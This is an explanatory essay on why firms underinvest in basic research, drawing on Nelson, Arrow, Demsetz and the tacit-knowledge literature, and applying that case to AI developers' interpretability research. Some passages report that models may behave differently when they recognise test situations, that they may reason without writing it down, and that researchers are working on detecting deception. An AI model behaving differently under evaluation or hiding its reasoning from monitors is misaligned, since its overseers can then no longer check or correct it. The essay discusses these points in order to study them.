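# Why firms underinvest in basic research, and whether AI developers will underinvest in understanding their own models

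## Basic research, public goods and the study of AI models

Basic research seeks understanding without aiming at a particular product or practical goal. Economists have argued since Richard Nelson in 1959 and Kenneth Arrow in 1962 that private firms pay for too little of it, because most of the benefit goes to people who paid nothing. The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models may be a new case of this. They sell systems whose inner workings they do not fully understand, and research into those workings looks at least partly like basic research.

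### Basic and applied research

The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), a handbook for statisticians who measure research spending, defines basic research as work done mainly to learn about the foundations of phenomena, "without any particular application or use in view". Applied research also produces new knowledge, but for a specific practical purpose. Experimental development uses knowledge from research and experience to create or improve products and processes.

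In practice the boundaries between these categories are blurred. Within basic research, the OECD separates "pure" work, which people do for the sake of knowledge alone, from "oriented" work, which they expect to yield a broad base of knowledge for solving present or future problems. Its example of oriented work is research on energy saving that has a general direction but no specific use in view. So it makes sense to think of a range from pure basic research to work on a named product. A single line of work can move along this range, for instance when a company opens a new project to follow up a promising basic result.

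Basic research does not always come before development. Development work can contribute to basic research, and basic research can lead directly to a product. This matters for AI, where working products came well before any science of how they work.

### Public goods

The OECD also notes that researchers usually publish the results of basic research rather than sell them. Selling them would often be difficult because knowledge can be a public good, which means that one person can use it without leaving less for others (non-rivalry) and that it is hard to keep others from using it (non-excludability). A streetlight has both properties. If Bob pays for one outside his house, his neighbour Sally can also walk home under it, and this leaves no less light for him.

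A good can have one property without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the cinema as an example. One person watching a film does not use it up for the rest of the audience, but the cinema can turn away anyone without a ticket. Fish in the open sea are the reverse case. It is hard to keep other boats out, and each fish one boat catches leaves one fewer for the rest.

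A new chemical process, for example, is non-rival, because any number of factories can run it without wearing it out. If the inventor publishes the process without patenting it, anyone may use it, and it is a public good. If the inventor patents it, it is still non-rival, but the inventor can shut others out. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1989) bases a theory of economic growth on this second case, treating technology as a "nonrival, partially excludable good". It concludes that, in its model, too little human capital (people's skills and training) goes into research.

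Whether a good is excludable depends on law and technology as well as on the good itself. Television signals once reached anybody with an aerial, but as Cowen points out in *Public Goods*, cable companies learned to scramble them so that only subscribers could easily watch.

When people can't be excluded from a good, each has a reason to let somebody else pay for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a radio station that costs 150 to set up and is worth 100 each to Bob and Sally. If they split the cost, each comes out 25 ahead. If Sally pays alone, she loses 50 and Bob gets the full 100 for nothing. Each does better by not paying, whatever the other does, so the station is never built. Two firms face the same problem with a piece of research that either could copy. They could sign a contract to share the bill, but as Cowen notes, bargaining is costly and some parties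 hold out for a better deal. It may also be impractical to contact everyone who stands to benefit.

### Spillovers and the meaning of "too little"

A spillover is a benefit of research that reaches those who did not pay for it. Appropriability is the extent to which those who pay for knowledge can capture the value it creates, for example through patents or secrecy. The private return is the gain from research to the firm that paid for it, and the social return is the gain to everyone, including that firm. According to Joe Mattey, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, spillovers raise the social return to research without raising the private return.

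Underinvestment in research means spending less than the amount at which the last dollar spent brings society a dollar of benefit. Suppose a firm can choose among four research projects that cost $10 million each.

| Project | Gain to the firm | Gain to everyone, including the firm |
|---|---|---|
| A | $40 million | $80 million |
| B | $15 million | $30 million |
| C | $6 million | $14 million |
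| D | $2 million | $7 million |

The firm funds A and B, which pay for themselves, and turns down C, which would lose it $4 million but leave society as a whole $4 million better off. Nobody should fund D, because it costs more than it is worth to society. The right amount of research spending is therefore $30 million, and the firm, which spends $20 million, underinvests by $10 million.

A firm underinvests in research when it drops projects like C that are worth doing. This can happen even when its research budget is large. If the table were in billions instead of millions, the firm would spend $20 billion, and that would still be too little. Large spillovers don't always lead to underinvestment, since the firm pays for project A even though half its value goes to outsiders. In real life nobody has the table, and most of the difficulty in this subject comes from trying to guess what is in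 it.

Value can also be lost after the research is done. Mattey argues that society gains most when the price of a finished good is close to the cost of supplying one more user, and for knowledge that cost is near zero. But a firm that gave away all its results could never earn back what it spent on the research. Patents and secrecy give firms a reason to do research, but they also keep people from using results that would cost almost nothing to share.

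### Frontier developers and the models they train

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google (through Google DeepMind). The California act reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Because a fixed threshold goes out of date, the act also requires a state department to review the definition every year.

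These models are neural networks, which are very large webs of simple calculating units called neurons. The strength of each connection between neurons is a number called a weight, which is set during training. To train a language model, a developer runs huge amounts of text through the network and has it predict what comes next. Each time, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to make the right answer a little more likely. Nobody chooses the value of any particular weight. Once training ends, the weights determine how the model behaves. Some developers let anyone download the weights (open-weight models), and others keep them private (closed-weight models).

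This is why people in the field describe models as grown. Alex Mallen, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that developers have much less power to design specific behaviours than programmers of ordinary software do: "Instead, you're sort of growing it."

A developer can look up every weight in its model and record what every neuron does while the model answers a question. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* points out that this access is a better start than most natural sciences get, since obtaining the information is a major obstacle for them. But the developer lacks an account of what the numbers mean. The essay compares this to the period before anyone had worked out thermodynamics, when people ran steam engines knowing that they worked but not why.

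The numbers inside a model are hard to interpret partly because there are so many of them. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* puts a modern model at millions of neurons and trillions of weights. Individual neurons are also hard to interpret. Researchers hoped to find one neuron for cats, another for chairs and so on, but found something closer to a code in which neurons 1 and 2 together mean cat, 1 and 3 mean chair, and 2 and 3 mean bread. Such a code lets a network represent far more concepts than it has neurons, but it also means that each neuron helps represent several unrelated concepts.

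Testing a model from the outside does not make up for a poor understanding of how it works. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that developers cannot put a model into every situation it might meet, so they rely on limited tests and observations and hope that the results carry over. Newer models are also better at recognizing artificial situations, and they may behave differently when they recognize one.

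Researchers disagree about how opaque the models are. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, argued that much of the apparent jumble in what neurons respond to comes from bad tools and a failure of imagination. For example, one well-known neuron in an image model responds to the faces of foxes and the fronts of cars, and he interprets it as a detector of pointy things. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports his numbers for GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI language model with 307,200 neurons. In 2023 he could interpret 1.7% of them. He now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The two figures probably don't measure quite the same thing, and the model is tiny by current standards. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that knowing some of what a neuron does will ever guarantee the complete picture, since a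 neuron that looks harmless could play a different part in combination with others.

If Cammarata is right, understanding models becomes cheaper, but developers may still do too little of it. If the cost of each project in the table above were halved to $5 million, the firm would fund C. It would still turn down D, even though D would now be worth doing, because D is worth $7 million to everyone and only $2 million to the firm.

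### Interpretability and three kinds of knowledge

Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour by what happens inside it. One of the simplest techniques is the linear probe. A researcher gives a model many passages about cats and averages how strongly each neuron responds. In a toy model with three neurons, the averages might be 0.8, 0 and 0.35. These numbers define a direction in three-dimensional space, and the researcher can then check how closely the model's activity on new text aligns with it. If the two align closely, the model is probably representing cats, whether or not the word appears in its answer.

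It is clear why developers care if the example is deception instead of cats. Axios quotes Google DeepMind researchers who are looking for gaps between the reasoning a model writes out and its internal state. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team is changing its priorities partly because reading the written reasoning may become a less reliable check as models do more of their problem-solving without writing it down.

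That change also shows that interpretability research ranges from basic to applied. Anthropic's team used to aim mainly to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, a long-term programme that fits the OECD's description of oriented basic research fairly well. Lindsey writes that the team now puts more weight on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, while continuing some basic science. A year earlier, Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a similar shift at Google DeepMind, from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular problems directly. So a developer with a large interpretability team may not be funding much basic research.

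It helps to separate what this research produces into three kinds of knowledge:

- General findings about how such models work. The many-to-many code described above is one. Another, from Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, concerns the way a language model picks up a pattern from the text in front of it. The researchers' hypothesis is that this depends mainly on "induction heads", components that look back for an earlier occurrence of the current text and predict that whatever followed it then will follow again.
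- Methods for studying models. Linear probes belong here, and so do sparse autoencoders, which are small extra networks that re-express a model's activity as a longer list of features, in the hope that a person can read each one. Methods vary a lot in how well they hold up. Astral Codex Ten recounts that different teams mapped the same model in this general way and got different results, and that the maps mostly failed to beat simpler techniques at practical jobs such as lie detection. Researchers writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) nonetheless call sparse autoencoders a valuable tool.
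- Facts about one particular model. Lindsey reports, for example, that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This tells Anthropic and its customers something important about Mythos 5.2, and it tells a rival very little about the rival's own model.

A single project can produce more than one kind of knowledge. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a method called circuit tracing to study one Anthropic model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Other researchers can use the method on other models. The findings about Haiku will matter less once people stop using it, except where the same mechanisms appear in other models.

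Spillovers and appropriability are likely to differ between the three kinds, so a developer could do plenty of one and neglect another. There are also two questions about frontier developers, one for each way of losing value. The first is whether they will fund too little work on understanding their models, compared with what that work would be worth to everyone, and the second is whether they will share too little of what they learn. A company might fund this work well and still share too little, for example by spending heavily and publishing nothing.

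## Nelson and Arrow's argument that firms underinvest

### The RAND Corporation in the late 1950s

In the late 1950s Richard Nelson worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. He belonged to a group led by Burton Klein that studied the economics of research and development (R&D). Kenneth Arrow, whose own paper on the subject gives RAND as his affiliation, often talked with the group, as Nelson (2006) recalls in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*.

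The Air Force had to choose aircraft and missiles before anyone knew which designs would work. Nelson's RAND memo, *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), examined when it makes sense to develop several rival designs at once. The case for doing so is clearest when the hoped-for advance is large, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes cost little compared with the finished system. R&D spending was also growing fast, from $5.4 billion in 1953 to an estimated $10 billion in 1958, according to Nelson's survey of earlier literature, *The Economics of Invention* (1959).

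Nelson published *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* in 1959. Arrow's paper appeared in 1962, in a book that Nelson edited after a 1960 conference at the University of Minnesota. In *Apresentação* (2008), an introduction to a reprint of Nelson's paper, Albuquerque credits the two papers with opening a new stage in the field, though economists had written about science since Adam Smith.

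### Nelson's argument

Nelson compared the social value of research with its social cost. A project's social value is the total benefit everyone gets from it over time, with later benefits counting for less. Its social cost is what the same people and equipment would otherwise have produced. As with the four projects in the earlier table, a firm counts only the benefits it can sell or use itself, so it invests too little.

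The profit motive leads a firm to spend the right amount on research if the firm can predict what it will invent and can charge users what the invention is worth to them. Applied research sometimes comes close to meeting these conditions, but basic research usually doesn't.

Basic research is valuable partly because it makes inventing cheaper. In *The Economics of Invention*, Nelson compares an inventor without a theory to someone searching a haystack for a needle one handful at a time. Charles Goodyear tried to improve rubber this way. The people who developed the contact method of making sulphuric acid had much better theory and could rule out many alternatives with pencil and paper. A firm may therefore be right not to work on a product it is sure customers want, because with present knowledge the search would cost more than the product would earn. Albuquerque considers this perhaps one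 of the main points of *The Simple Economics*.

So one might expect firms to be keen to pay for the missing knowledge. Nelson gave several reasons why they often are not.

The results may have little to do with the firm's business. Researchers doing basic work have loose goals and change direction when they find something more promising. Nelson's example was Louis Pasteur's work on chicken cholera. Pasteur accidentally gave some chickens a weak strain, and they fell ill and recovered. He didn't want to waste them, so he later gave them a fresh culture that should have killed them. They stayed healthy, and Pasteur switched to finding out why. Now imagine that a poultry company had paid for this. It could have used a vaccine for chickens, but most of the value lay in the general idea that a weakened germ can protect against a strong one, and that idea was worth far more to human medicine than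 to poultry farming. (Nelson thought that firms with many different products were better placed to use such surprises.)

Patents also help firms less with basic research than with finished products. Nelson assumed in 1959 that nobody could patent a natural law or fact. New scientific knowledge is often most valuable as an input to other people's research, and the firm that funded it has little chance of being paid for that use.

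Firms also wait a long time for returns from basic research. Time's *$5 Billion Investment in Abundance* traces nylon to basic research on molecular structures that Wallace Carothers began at Du Pont in 1927. Mass production started in 1939, after five years and $27 million of applied research. European scientists quickly used Carothers' findings to develop other synthetic fibres. Du Pont did very well out of nylon despite the long delay and large spillovers, but both make basic research a worse investment. If a firm discounts the future at 10 percent a year, $100 million in twelve years is worth about $32 million to it today, compared with about $62 million to a society that discounts at 4 percent. The delay leads to underinvestment only if firms discount the future more than society does, which Nelson thought likely for firms worried about short-term survival.

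Risk also discourages firms from investing. Suppose a project costs $10 million and has one chance in ten of paying $150 million. On average it earns $5 million more than it costs. A firm that can afford only one such project has a 90% chance of losing its money, and may well turn the project down. A government that funds a hundred of them spends $1 billion and can expect about $1.5 billion back. Risk would therefore give firms a reason to underinvest even if they captured the whole value of every success.

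Nelson saw the same conflict as Mattey between sharing research and profiting from it. If a firm in a competitive industry keeps its findings secret, it has a better chance of earning its money back, but other researchers can't build on the work. Nelson concluded that universities were better suited to basic research than firms, since academics have good reasons to publish quickly. He also suggested that firms in an industry could share a laboratory. He did not think either would happen on the right scale by itself. Albuquerque notes that Nelson wrote that basic research should be a matter of conscious social policy.

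Nelson argued that the United States was spending too little on basic research, even though the government was already paying for a lot of research. Some firms did basic research for profit. If they were sensible, the last dollar they spent earned them about a dollar, and it was worth more than that to society because part of the benefit went to others. Nelson therefore took the existence of private basic research as evidence that the government should fund more, if it could buy the same research at the same cost. He admitted that publicly and privately funded basic research are not interchangeable, which weakens the argument. A firm may be funding exactly the projects that help it most, and the next project a government would fund could be much less useful.

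### Arrow's argument

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, asked more generally whether perfect competition leads to the best use of resources for producing knowledge. Economists had shown that competition is efficient under certain conditions. Arrow argued that invention violates three of them because it involves uncertainty, indivisibility and limited appropriability.

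Arrow explained uncertainty with a farmer who has to plant wheat before knowing how much it will rain. In an ideal economy, the farmer could sell some contracts to deliver a set amount of wheat if the rain is good, and others that apply if it is bad. The risk would then pass to people who didn't mind it, and the farmer, whose income would be certain, could plant whatever was most productive. Real economies have only partial substitutes for these contracts, such as insurance and shares.

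Insurance works badly for research because it changes how people behave. A fire insurance policy worth more than the house would give the owner a reason to burn it down. Similarly, an inventor fully insured against failure has much less reason to succeed. Shareholders can spread their risk by owning a little of many companies, but then managers no longer receive the full reward for their good decisions. Arrow thought the best private solution was a large company that in effect insures itself by running many small projects, but he called this imperfect. Since inventors can't pass on all the risk, they do too little risky work.

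Indivisibility means that a piece of knowledge costs the same to produce however many people use it. A firm that discovers a better way to make steel does not have to pay for the discovery again when it doubles its output. The efficient price of the discovery is therefore close to zero, which would earn the discoverer almost nothing.

Limited appropriability makes it hard for the discoverer to charge even when it wants to. In Arrow's example, a researcher finds through elaborate tests that a metal resists high heat. To capture the full value of the finding, the researcher would have to collect a payment from everyone who uses the metal for its heat resistance. If the finding prompts another researcher to test chemically related metals, that researcher should pay something too, as should anyone who benefits from what they discover. No patent office could run such a system. Secrecy also gives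 incomplete protection, because using knowledge in a product tends to reveal it and employees take it with them when they change jobs.

### The buyer who cannot value information until he has it

Arrow showed why researchers can't easily solve these problems by selling what they know. A buyer doesn't know what a piece of information is worth until he has it, and once he has it he no longer needs to pay. Economists now call this the information paradox.

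Suppose an AI developer works out how to detect deception inside its models and offers to sell the method to a rival. The rival will want to know how it works and how reliable it is before agreeing to a price. A full explanation would let the rival's engineers build it themselves, but with a vague one the rival has to guess what the method is worth.

Arrow suggested that buyers in this position might pay the average value of information of that type. Say that one finding in ten is worth $1 million to the buyer and the others are worth nothing. If the buyer can't tell them apart, it will pay at most $100,000 for any of them. A research team that spent $300,000 to produce the million-dollar finding would lose at least $200,000. Also, if buyers value a finding differently, one with little use for it may buy it while one who needs it badly does not.

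This problem goes away if the seller can still control how people use the information after disclosing it. A strong patent gives the inventor this control, so they can explain the invention to everyone and still charge for its use. The paradox is therefore most serious for knowledge that patents protect poorly, which includes much basic knowledge.

### Why basic research fares worst

Arrow thought all these problems were more severe for basic research, because its output serves only as an input to further research. It is harder to charge someone for using an idea in their research than for using it in a product. The idea's value is also harder to guess, so buyers are more likely to underestimate it. A firm that does basic research will probably profit from it only if it stops other firms from using the results.

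But stopping them makes everybody's research less efficient. At the start of a line of research, nobody knows which approach will work, so it makes sense to try many and drop the weaker ones as results come in. This works best when each team knows what the others have found. If ten firms keep their results secret, several of them may spend years on an approach that another has already ruled out.

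### Why successful capture means underuse

Arrow argued that giving inventors stronger rights would not fully solve the problem, because an inventor who succeeds in charging for knowledge necessarily keeps some people from using it.

Here is an example with made-up numbers. Several competing firms make a product for $10 a unit. At a price of p dollars, customers buy (12 − p) thousand units a year, so at $10 they buy 2,000. An inventor then finds a way to make it for $1 and gets a perfect patent. The inventor earns the most by charging the firms a royalty of $5.50 a unit. The price falls to $6.50 and sales rise to 5,500 a year.

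| Who gains | Gain per year with a royalty of $5.50 | Gain per year if anyone may use the method free |
|---|---|---|
| Inventor | $30,250 | $0 |
| Customers | $13,125 | $58,500 |
| Total | $43,375 | $58,500 |

The royalty loses $15,125 a year in benefit that customers would have got from units they value at more than the $1 production cost but less than the $6.50 price. Free use avoids this loss, but then the inventor earns nothing and may not bother to develop the invention. Even with a perfect patent, the inventor captures only about half of what the invention could be worth.

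If the new method had been a smaller improvement that cut the cost only to $9, the inventor would charge $1, the price would stay at $10, and the inventor would receive the entire benefit. Arrow tentatively suggested from this that markets are biased against major inventions in particular. He also argued that a monopolist has less reason to invent than an inventor who sells to competing firms.

Arrow argued that to avoid both underinvestment and underuse, the government or some other body that doesn't depend on profit would have to pay for research and let everyone use the results.

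### How large the shortfall could be

How much a firm underspends on research depends on how quickly the research runs into diminishing returns, as some simple algebra shows. You can't work out the size of the shortfall from the information paradox or the royalty example alone.

Suppose that spending R on research creates a total value of 2A√R, where A is a number that describes how productive research is in that field. The square root means that each extra dollar adds less than the one before. Society's net gain is the value minus the cost:

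2A√R − R

An extra dollar of spending adds A/√R dollars of value. Society should keep spending until this equals one dollar, which happens at R = A².

Now suppose that a firm captures 40 percent of the value. Its own net gain is:

0.4 × 2A√R − R = 0.8A√R − R

An extra dollar of spending now brings the firm 0.4A/√R dollars. The firm increases spending until this equals one dollar, so √R = 0.4A and R = 0.16A², which is 16 percent of the best amount. With this curve, the fraction of the best amount that a firm spends is always the square of the share it captures.

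With A = 10 and all amounts in millions of dollars, the figures are:

| | Best for society | Best for the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending | 100 | 16 |
| Total value created | 200 | 80 |
| Net gain to society | 100 | 64 |
| Net gain to the firm | −20 | 16 |

The firm would lose $20 million if it spent what is best for society. It spends 84 percent less, but society still gets 64 percent of the possible net gain, because the firm does the most valuable research first.

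The 16 percent depends on the assumed curve, and the 40 percent is an invented number. If value grew with the fifth root of R instead of the square root, returns would fall off faster and the firm would spend about 32 percent of the best amount. If value grew with R to the power 0.8, returns would fall off more slowly and the firm would spend about 1 percent.

The shortfall can even be zero. Suppose that each dollar of research creates $3 of value up to a limit of $50 million in spending, and nothing after that. A firm that captures 40 percent of the value gets $1.20 for each dollar and spends the full $50 million, which is the right amount for society. Knowledge Problem's *Should the Government Fund Scientific Research?* makes the general point that someone who gets enough of the benefit to cover the cost of the next unit will provide it, even if others benefit for free.

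That is correct, and project A in the earlier table is an example. But the firm may also be turning down research that is worth doing. In the square root example, the firm receives 40 percent of the value of its research, so it stops spending when the last dollar is worth $2.50 to society and $1 to the firm. The next few dollars would be worth almost as much. Research is probably more like this example than the one with a sudden limit, since there is usually another worthwhile question to ask. But this is an assumption, and someone who thinks a field is nearly exhausted could reasonably reject it.

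### Demsetz's objection

Arrow summed up by saying that a free enterprise economy will underinvest in research "as compared with an ideal". The economist Demsetz (1969), in *Information and Efficiency*, thought that this was the wrong comparison. In a passage that opens a chapter of Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023), he contrasts the "nirvana approach", which sets a real institution against an ideal one, with an approach that compares real institutions with each other. He thought that the nirvana approach led people into three fallacies: "the grass is always greener", "the free lunch" and "the people could be different". They apply to Arrow's argument roughly as follows:

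- The grass is always greener. Arrow moves from the fact that markets fall short of the ideal to the need for government funding, but governments fall short of the ideal too.
- The free lunch. Arrow counts the lack of insurance against every risk as a failure of the market. But running a market for every risk would itself be expensive. If it would cost more than it saved, doing without it is not a waste.
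- The people could be different. Arrow treats it as a defect that people with insurance try less hard. But people are like this, and no arrangement that anyone could actually set up will change it.

Demsetz was right that a gap between the market and an ideal does not by itself justify a policy. Take project C from the earlier table, which costs $10 million and is worth $14 million to everyone. If a government agency funds it and wastes $2 million on administration, society still gains $2 million, but if the agency wastes $5 million, society loses $1 million. The agency might also mistakenly fund project D, which is worth less than it costs.

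But this doesn't affect the prediction about firms, because the firm will turn down project C whether or not anybody else could do it efficiently. So firms can underinvest even if the government shouldn't step in. Nelson and Arrow's argument gives quite strong support for the claim that firms underinvest and weaker support for government intervention.

Arrow also paid more attention to real institutions than the objection suggests. He spent the last pages of his paper on the practical problems of public funding. He thought the best a government could hope for was to estimate past returns to research and adjust spending accordingly, and that even this would be very hard. He acknowledged that contracts that reimburse a company's costs lead to abuses, and cited his RAND colleague Charles Hitch's view that governments tend to avoid risky inventions.

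Hitch went further in a comment printed after the paper. Before the Second World War, aircraft companies built prototypes with their own money and the Army flew them against each other. By the time he wrote, the Air Force usually picked a winner from drawings and then paid the company's development costs. Companies made optimistic promises to win and then faced no competition. Hitch thought the resulting waste was serious but had no practical alternative, since a new aircraft or missile could by then cost up to $2 billion to develop.

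Hybrid corn is a better example of public funding. Nelson describes how American agricultural experiment stations tied to universities worked out the basic breeding techniques and made them public, and how seed companies then used them to produce commercial varieties. These varieties made possible a dramatic rise in corn yields over the half-century after 1930. This is the kind of evidence Demsetz's objection calls for, because it shows a real institution doing something useful that firms could build on. But hybrid corn is a famous success, so we shouldn't assume that the average public research project does as well.

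### Nelson's reassessment in 2006

When Nelson reread the two papers in 2006, he was surprised that he still agreed with most of what he had written. But he had changed his mind about several things, and one of these changes brought him a little closer to Demsetz. He no longer liked to explain universities as a response to "market failure". Saying that universities do basic research because firms do it badly explains very little about why universities do it well or how scientific communities work. He thought economists should start with the whole range of institutions that do research and ask what each is good at.

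He also thought that both papers had oversimplified uncertainty by treating research as a gamble with known odds. In many real cases, the people involved did not imagine what eventually happened, so they could not have given it a probability. This is a problem for calculations like the one that gave 16 percent, which assume that the firm knows the curve. A firm that has no idea what its research will lead to may spend far less than the formula implies, or far more if its managers are optimists.

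Nelson had also been wrong about patents. In practice the line between a natural fact and an invention was blurry, and companies and universities obtained patents on isolated genes and other biological discoveries. One of his examples is a patent on an antibody that recognises stem cells, which also covered any other antibody that attached to the same target. The research came from Johns Hopkins University, and a single company held an exclusive licence. Another company was first to produce a workable way of isolating stem cells, but it lost a lawsuit over the patent and in effect closed down.

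This weakens the 1959 claim that nobody can own basic findings, but it makes Arrow's point about underuse look more serious, because a patent on a research finding can stop other people from doing research at all, while a patent on a product raises its price.

The biggest change came from Nelson's study of the transistor, which he published in 1962 in the same book as Arrow's paper. William Shockley and his team at Bell Laboratories had built a semiconductor device to amplify electrical signals. It did, but not in the way they had predicted. Shockley realised that the existing theory of semiconductors was wrong or incomplete, and worked on a better one, for which he received a Nobel Prize.

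In 1959 Nelson still half believed that basic researchers paid little attention to practical uses. The transistor, he wrote, "shook those blinders from my eyes". A good deal of basic research starts with the question of why a technology works. He might have seen this earlier, since his 1959 survey mentions that Carnot, Joule and Rankine worked on thermodynamics largely to understand and improve the steam engine.

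Nelson used the political scientist Donald Stokes's term "Pasteur's Quadrant" for fields where researchers seek deep understanding to solve practical problems. He included cancer research, materials science and computer science. He also cited two surveys in which industrial R&D managers named the academic fields that had contributed most to their work, and most of those fields were in Pasteur's Quadrant.

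This matters for companies that sell products they don't fully understand, as AI developers do. If the puzzle comes from a firm's own product, the answer is less likely to fall outside the firm's business than Nelson suggested in 1959. The firm has a reason to look for the answer and probably has better access to the product than anyone else. But a theory of how semiconductors behave is useful to everyone who makes them, and the firm that pays for it still gets only part of the benefit.

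*A Science Funding Contrarian*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes Terence Kealey's view that governments should stop paying for science and leave it to industry and philanthropists. Kealey argues that the case for public funding rests on a "linear model", in which basic research comes first and products follow, and that technology often comes first instead. The article accepts that influential advocates of public funding relied on this model, but rejects his conclusion. Nelson and Arrow's argument depends on how much of the benefit reaches people who didn't pay, and that share can be large whether the theory or the product comes first, so their argument doesn't need the linear model.

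Nelson did not think the transistor had overturned the main argument. In 2006 he still held that leaving firms to spend their own money "is not an arrangement that will get much basic research done", even though some big firms have substantial programmes.

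## The objection that scientific knowledge is hard to copy

Nelson and Arrow argued that once someone has made a discovery, others can use it cheaply. Some sociologists and economists think this is wrong or exaggerated. Anyone may read a scientific paper, but most readers couldn't repeat the experiment, and learning how could take them years. If copying is that hard, a firm that pays for research may keep more of the benefit than Nelson and Arrow thought.

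### Tacit knowledge and the TEA laser

This objection rests on the idea of tacit knowledge, which comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. Tacit knowledge is know-how that documents do not fully convey and that people pass on through practice and personal contact. Cyclists, for example, stay upright by steering towards the side they are starting to fall to, but few could tell you this, and someone who learns the rule from a book will still fall off. Polanyi thought that scientists rely on skills like this too.

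In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied how one such skill spread. In the late 1960s many laboratories wanted to get more power from gas lasers by running them at higher pressure, but the electric current then tended to collapse into an arc instead of spreading evenly through the gas. A Canadian defence laboratory avoided this by sending very short pulses across the laser instead of along it. The laboratory had a working device in early 1968, and the authorities kept it secret for two years. Physicists called it the TEA laser, for "transversely excited atmospheric".

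The laser was inexpensive, with equipment costing between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had built the simplest version before could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed people at all of them, and later at five North American laboratories that had helped pass on the technique.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that already had a working laser. Collins traced twelve main transfers of know-how, and in four of them someone went to work at another laboratory for a time. People also told him of two failed attempts to learn from somebody who had all the details but had never built the laser.

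Some of the gaps in the published articles were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that what you publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". But often the builders did not know which details mattered. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gives the example of a heavy capacitor that has to be close to the top electrode. Someone working from the circuit diagram would naturally put it on the bench, and the connecting lead would then be too long for the laser to work.

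Builders could also worry about details that did not matter. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. A laboratory that tried to follow the equations found the electrodes impossible to make. Another British laboratory built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American one built a working laser with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

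Collins chose a new, experimental field because tacit skills would be easy to see there, and he warned that it was not typical of science. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes another example, Russian measurements of sapphire's quality factor, which indicates how slowly a vibration in a material dies away. Scientists elsewhere did not manage to repeat the measurements until 1999, about 20 years after the originals and after some years of trying.

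### Callon's argument that a paper is useless on its own

In 1994 the French sociologist Michel Callon, in *La privatisation de la science est-elle inéluctable ?*, used Collins's work to argue that science is not a public good in the economists' sense at all. Imagine dropping thousands of copies of a paper over Texas, and sending out trained students and good instruments as well. Unless the paper, the students and the instruments end up in the same place, nothing will come of it. Callon therefore thought that economists were wrong to look only at the cost of copying the text. He listed four costs of using someone else's finding:

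1. Getting a copy of it.
2. Acquiring the skills, instruments and background knowledge needed to understand it.
3. Keeping these in working order.
4. Building the new experiment, process or product that puts the finding to use.

A Honda Accord has a high first cost and a negligible last one, while a scientific finding has a first cost close to zero and high costs for the rest. Callon concluded that two laboratories using the same equation do not share one good, just as two drivers who own the same model do not share one car. He also thought findings were easy to keep private because only a few specialists can use them. In his experience, scientists have more trouble getting colleagues to read their papers than keeping colleagues from reading them.

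Knowledge that is hard to copy can still be shared. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) gives the example of differential calculus, which is hard to teach but which any number of people can use once they have learned it. A second car costs about as much to make as the first, whereas a second laboratory has to train its staff but doesn't have to repeat the discovery. Suppose a discovery costs $100 million and each further laboratory needs $5 million to learn to use it. Ten laboratories that share the discovery spend $145 million in total. If each made the discovery separately, they would spend $1 billion.

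Callon's argument about exclusion is stronger. A laboratory that can't raise the $5 million can't use the discovery, just as a laboratory blocked by a patent can't. Knowledge can therefore be non-rival and still partly excludable, even without patents or secrecy.

Although Callon thought scientific knowledge was hard to copy, he did not think science could be left to markets. Once many people use a technology, it becomes cheaper to improve and companies build other products around it, so firms have good reasons to stay with it. Callon expected private science to concentrate on the same technologies, leaving society with fewer to choose from. He wanted governments to keep supporting science as a source of variety.

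### Tacit knowledge that people could write down

In *Toward a new economics of science*, the economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David (1994) accept that tacit knowledge matters, but analyze it using ordinary economics. They distinguish it from codified knowledge, which somebody has put into a standard form that is cheap to store and send. They treat the two as complements, meaning that each is worth more when the other is available. For example, a published laser design is worth more to a laboratory with an experienced builder.

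They also argued that how much researchers write down depends on what they gain and lose by doing so. Academic scientists get credit for being first, which gives them a reason to publish (Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues, 1996). The laser builders' behaviour suggests a weakness in this system, because a scientist can establish that he was first without explaining how to repeat his work.

Cowan, David and Foray (2000) argued in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* that people used the word "tacit" far too loosely. Some of the knowledge they call tacit may be impossible to put into words, but nobody has yet found it worthwhile to write much of it down. In other cases a manual exists, but members of the group learned it so long ago that they never open it. An outsider who sees them working without instructions may wrongly conclude that no instructions could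 exist.

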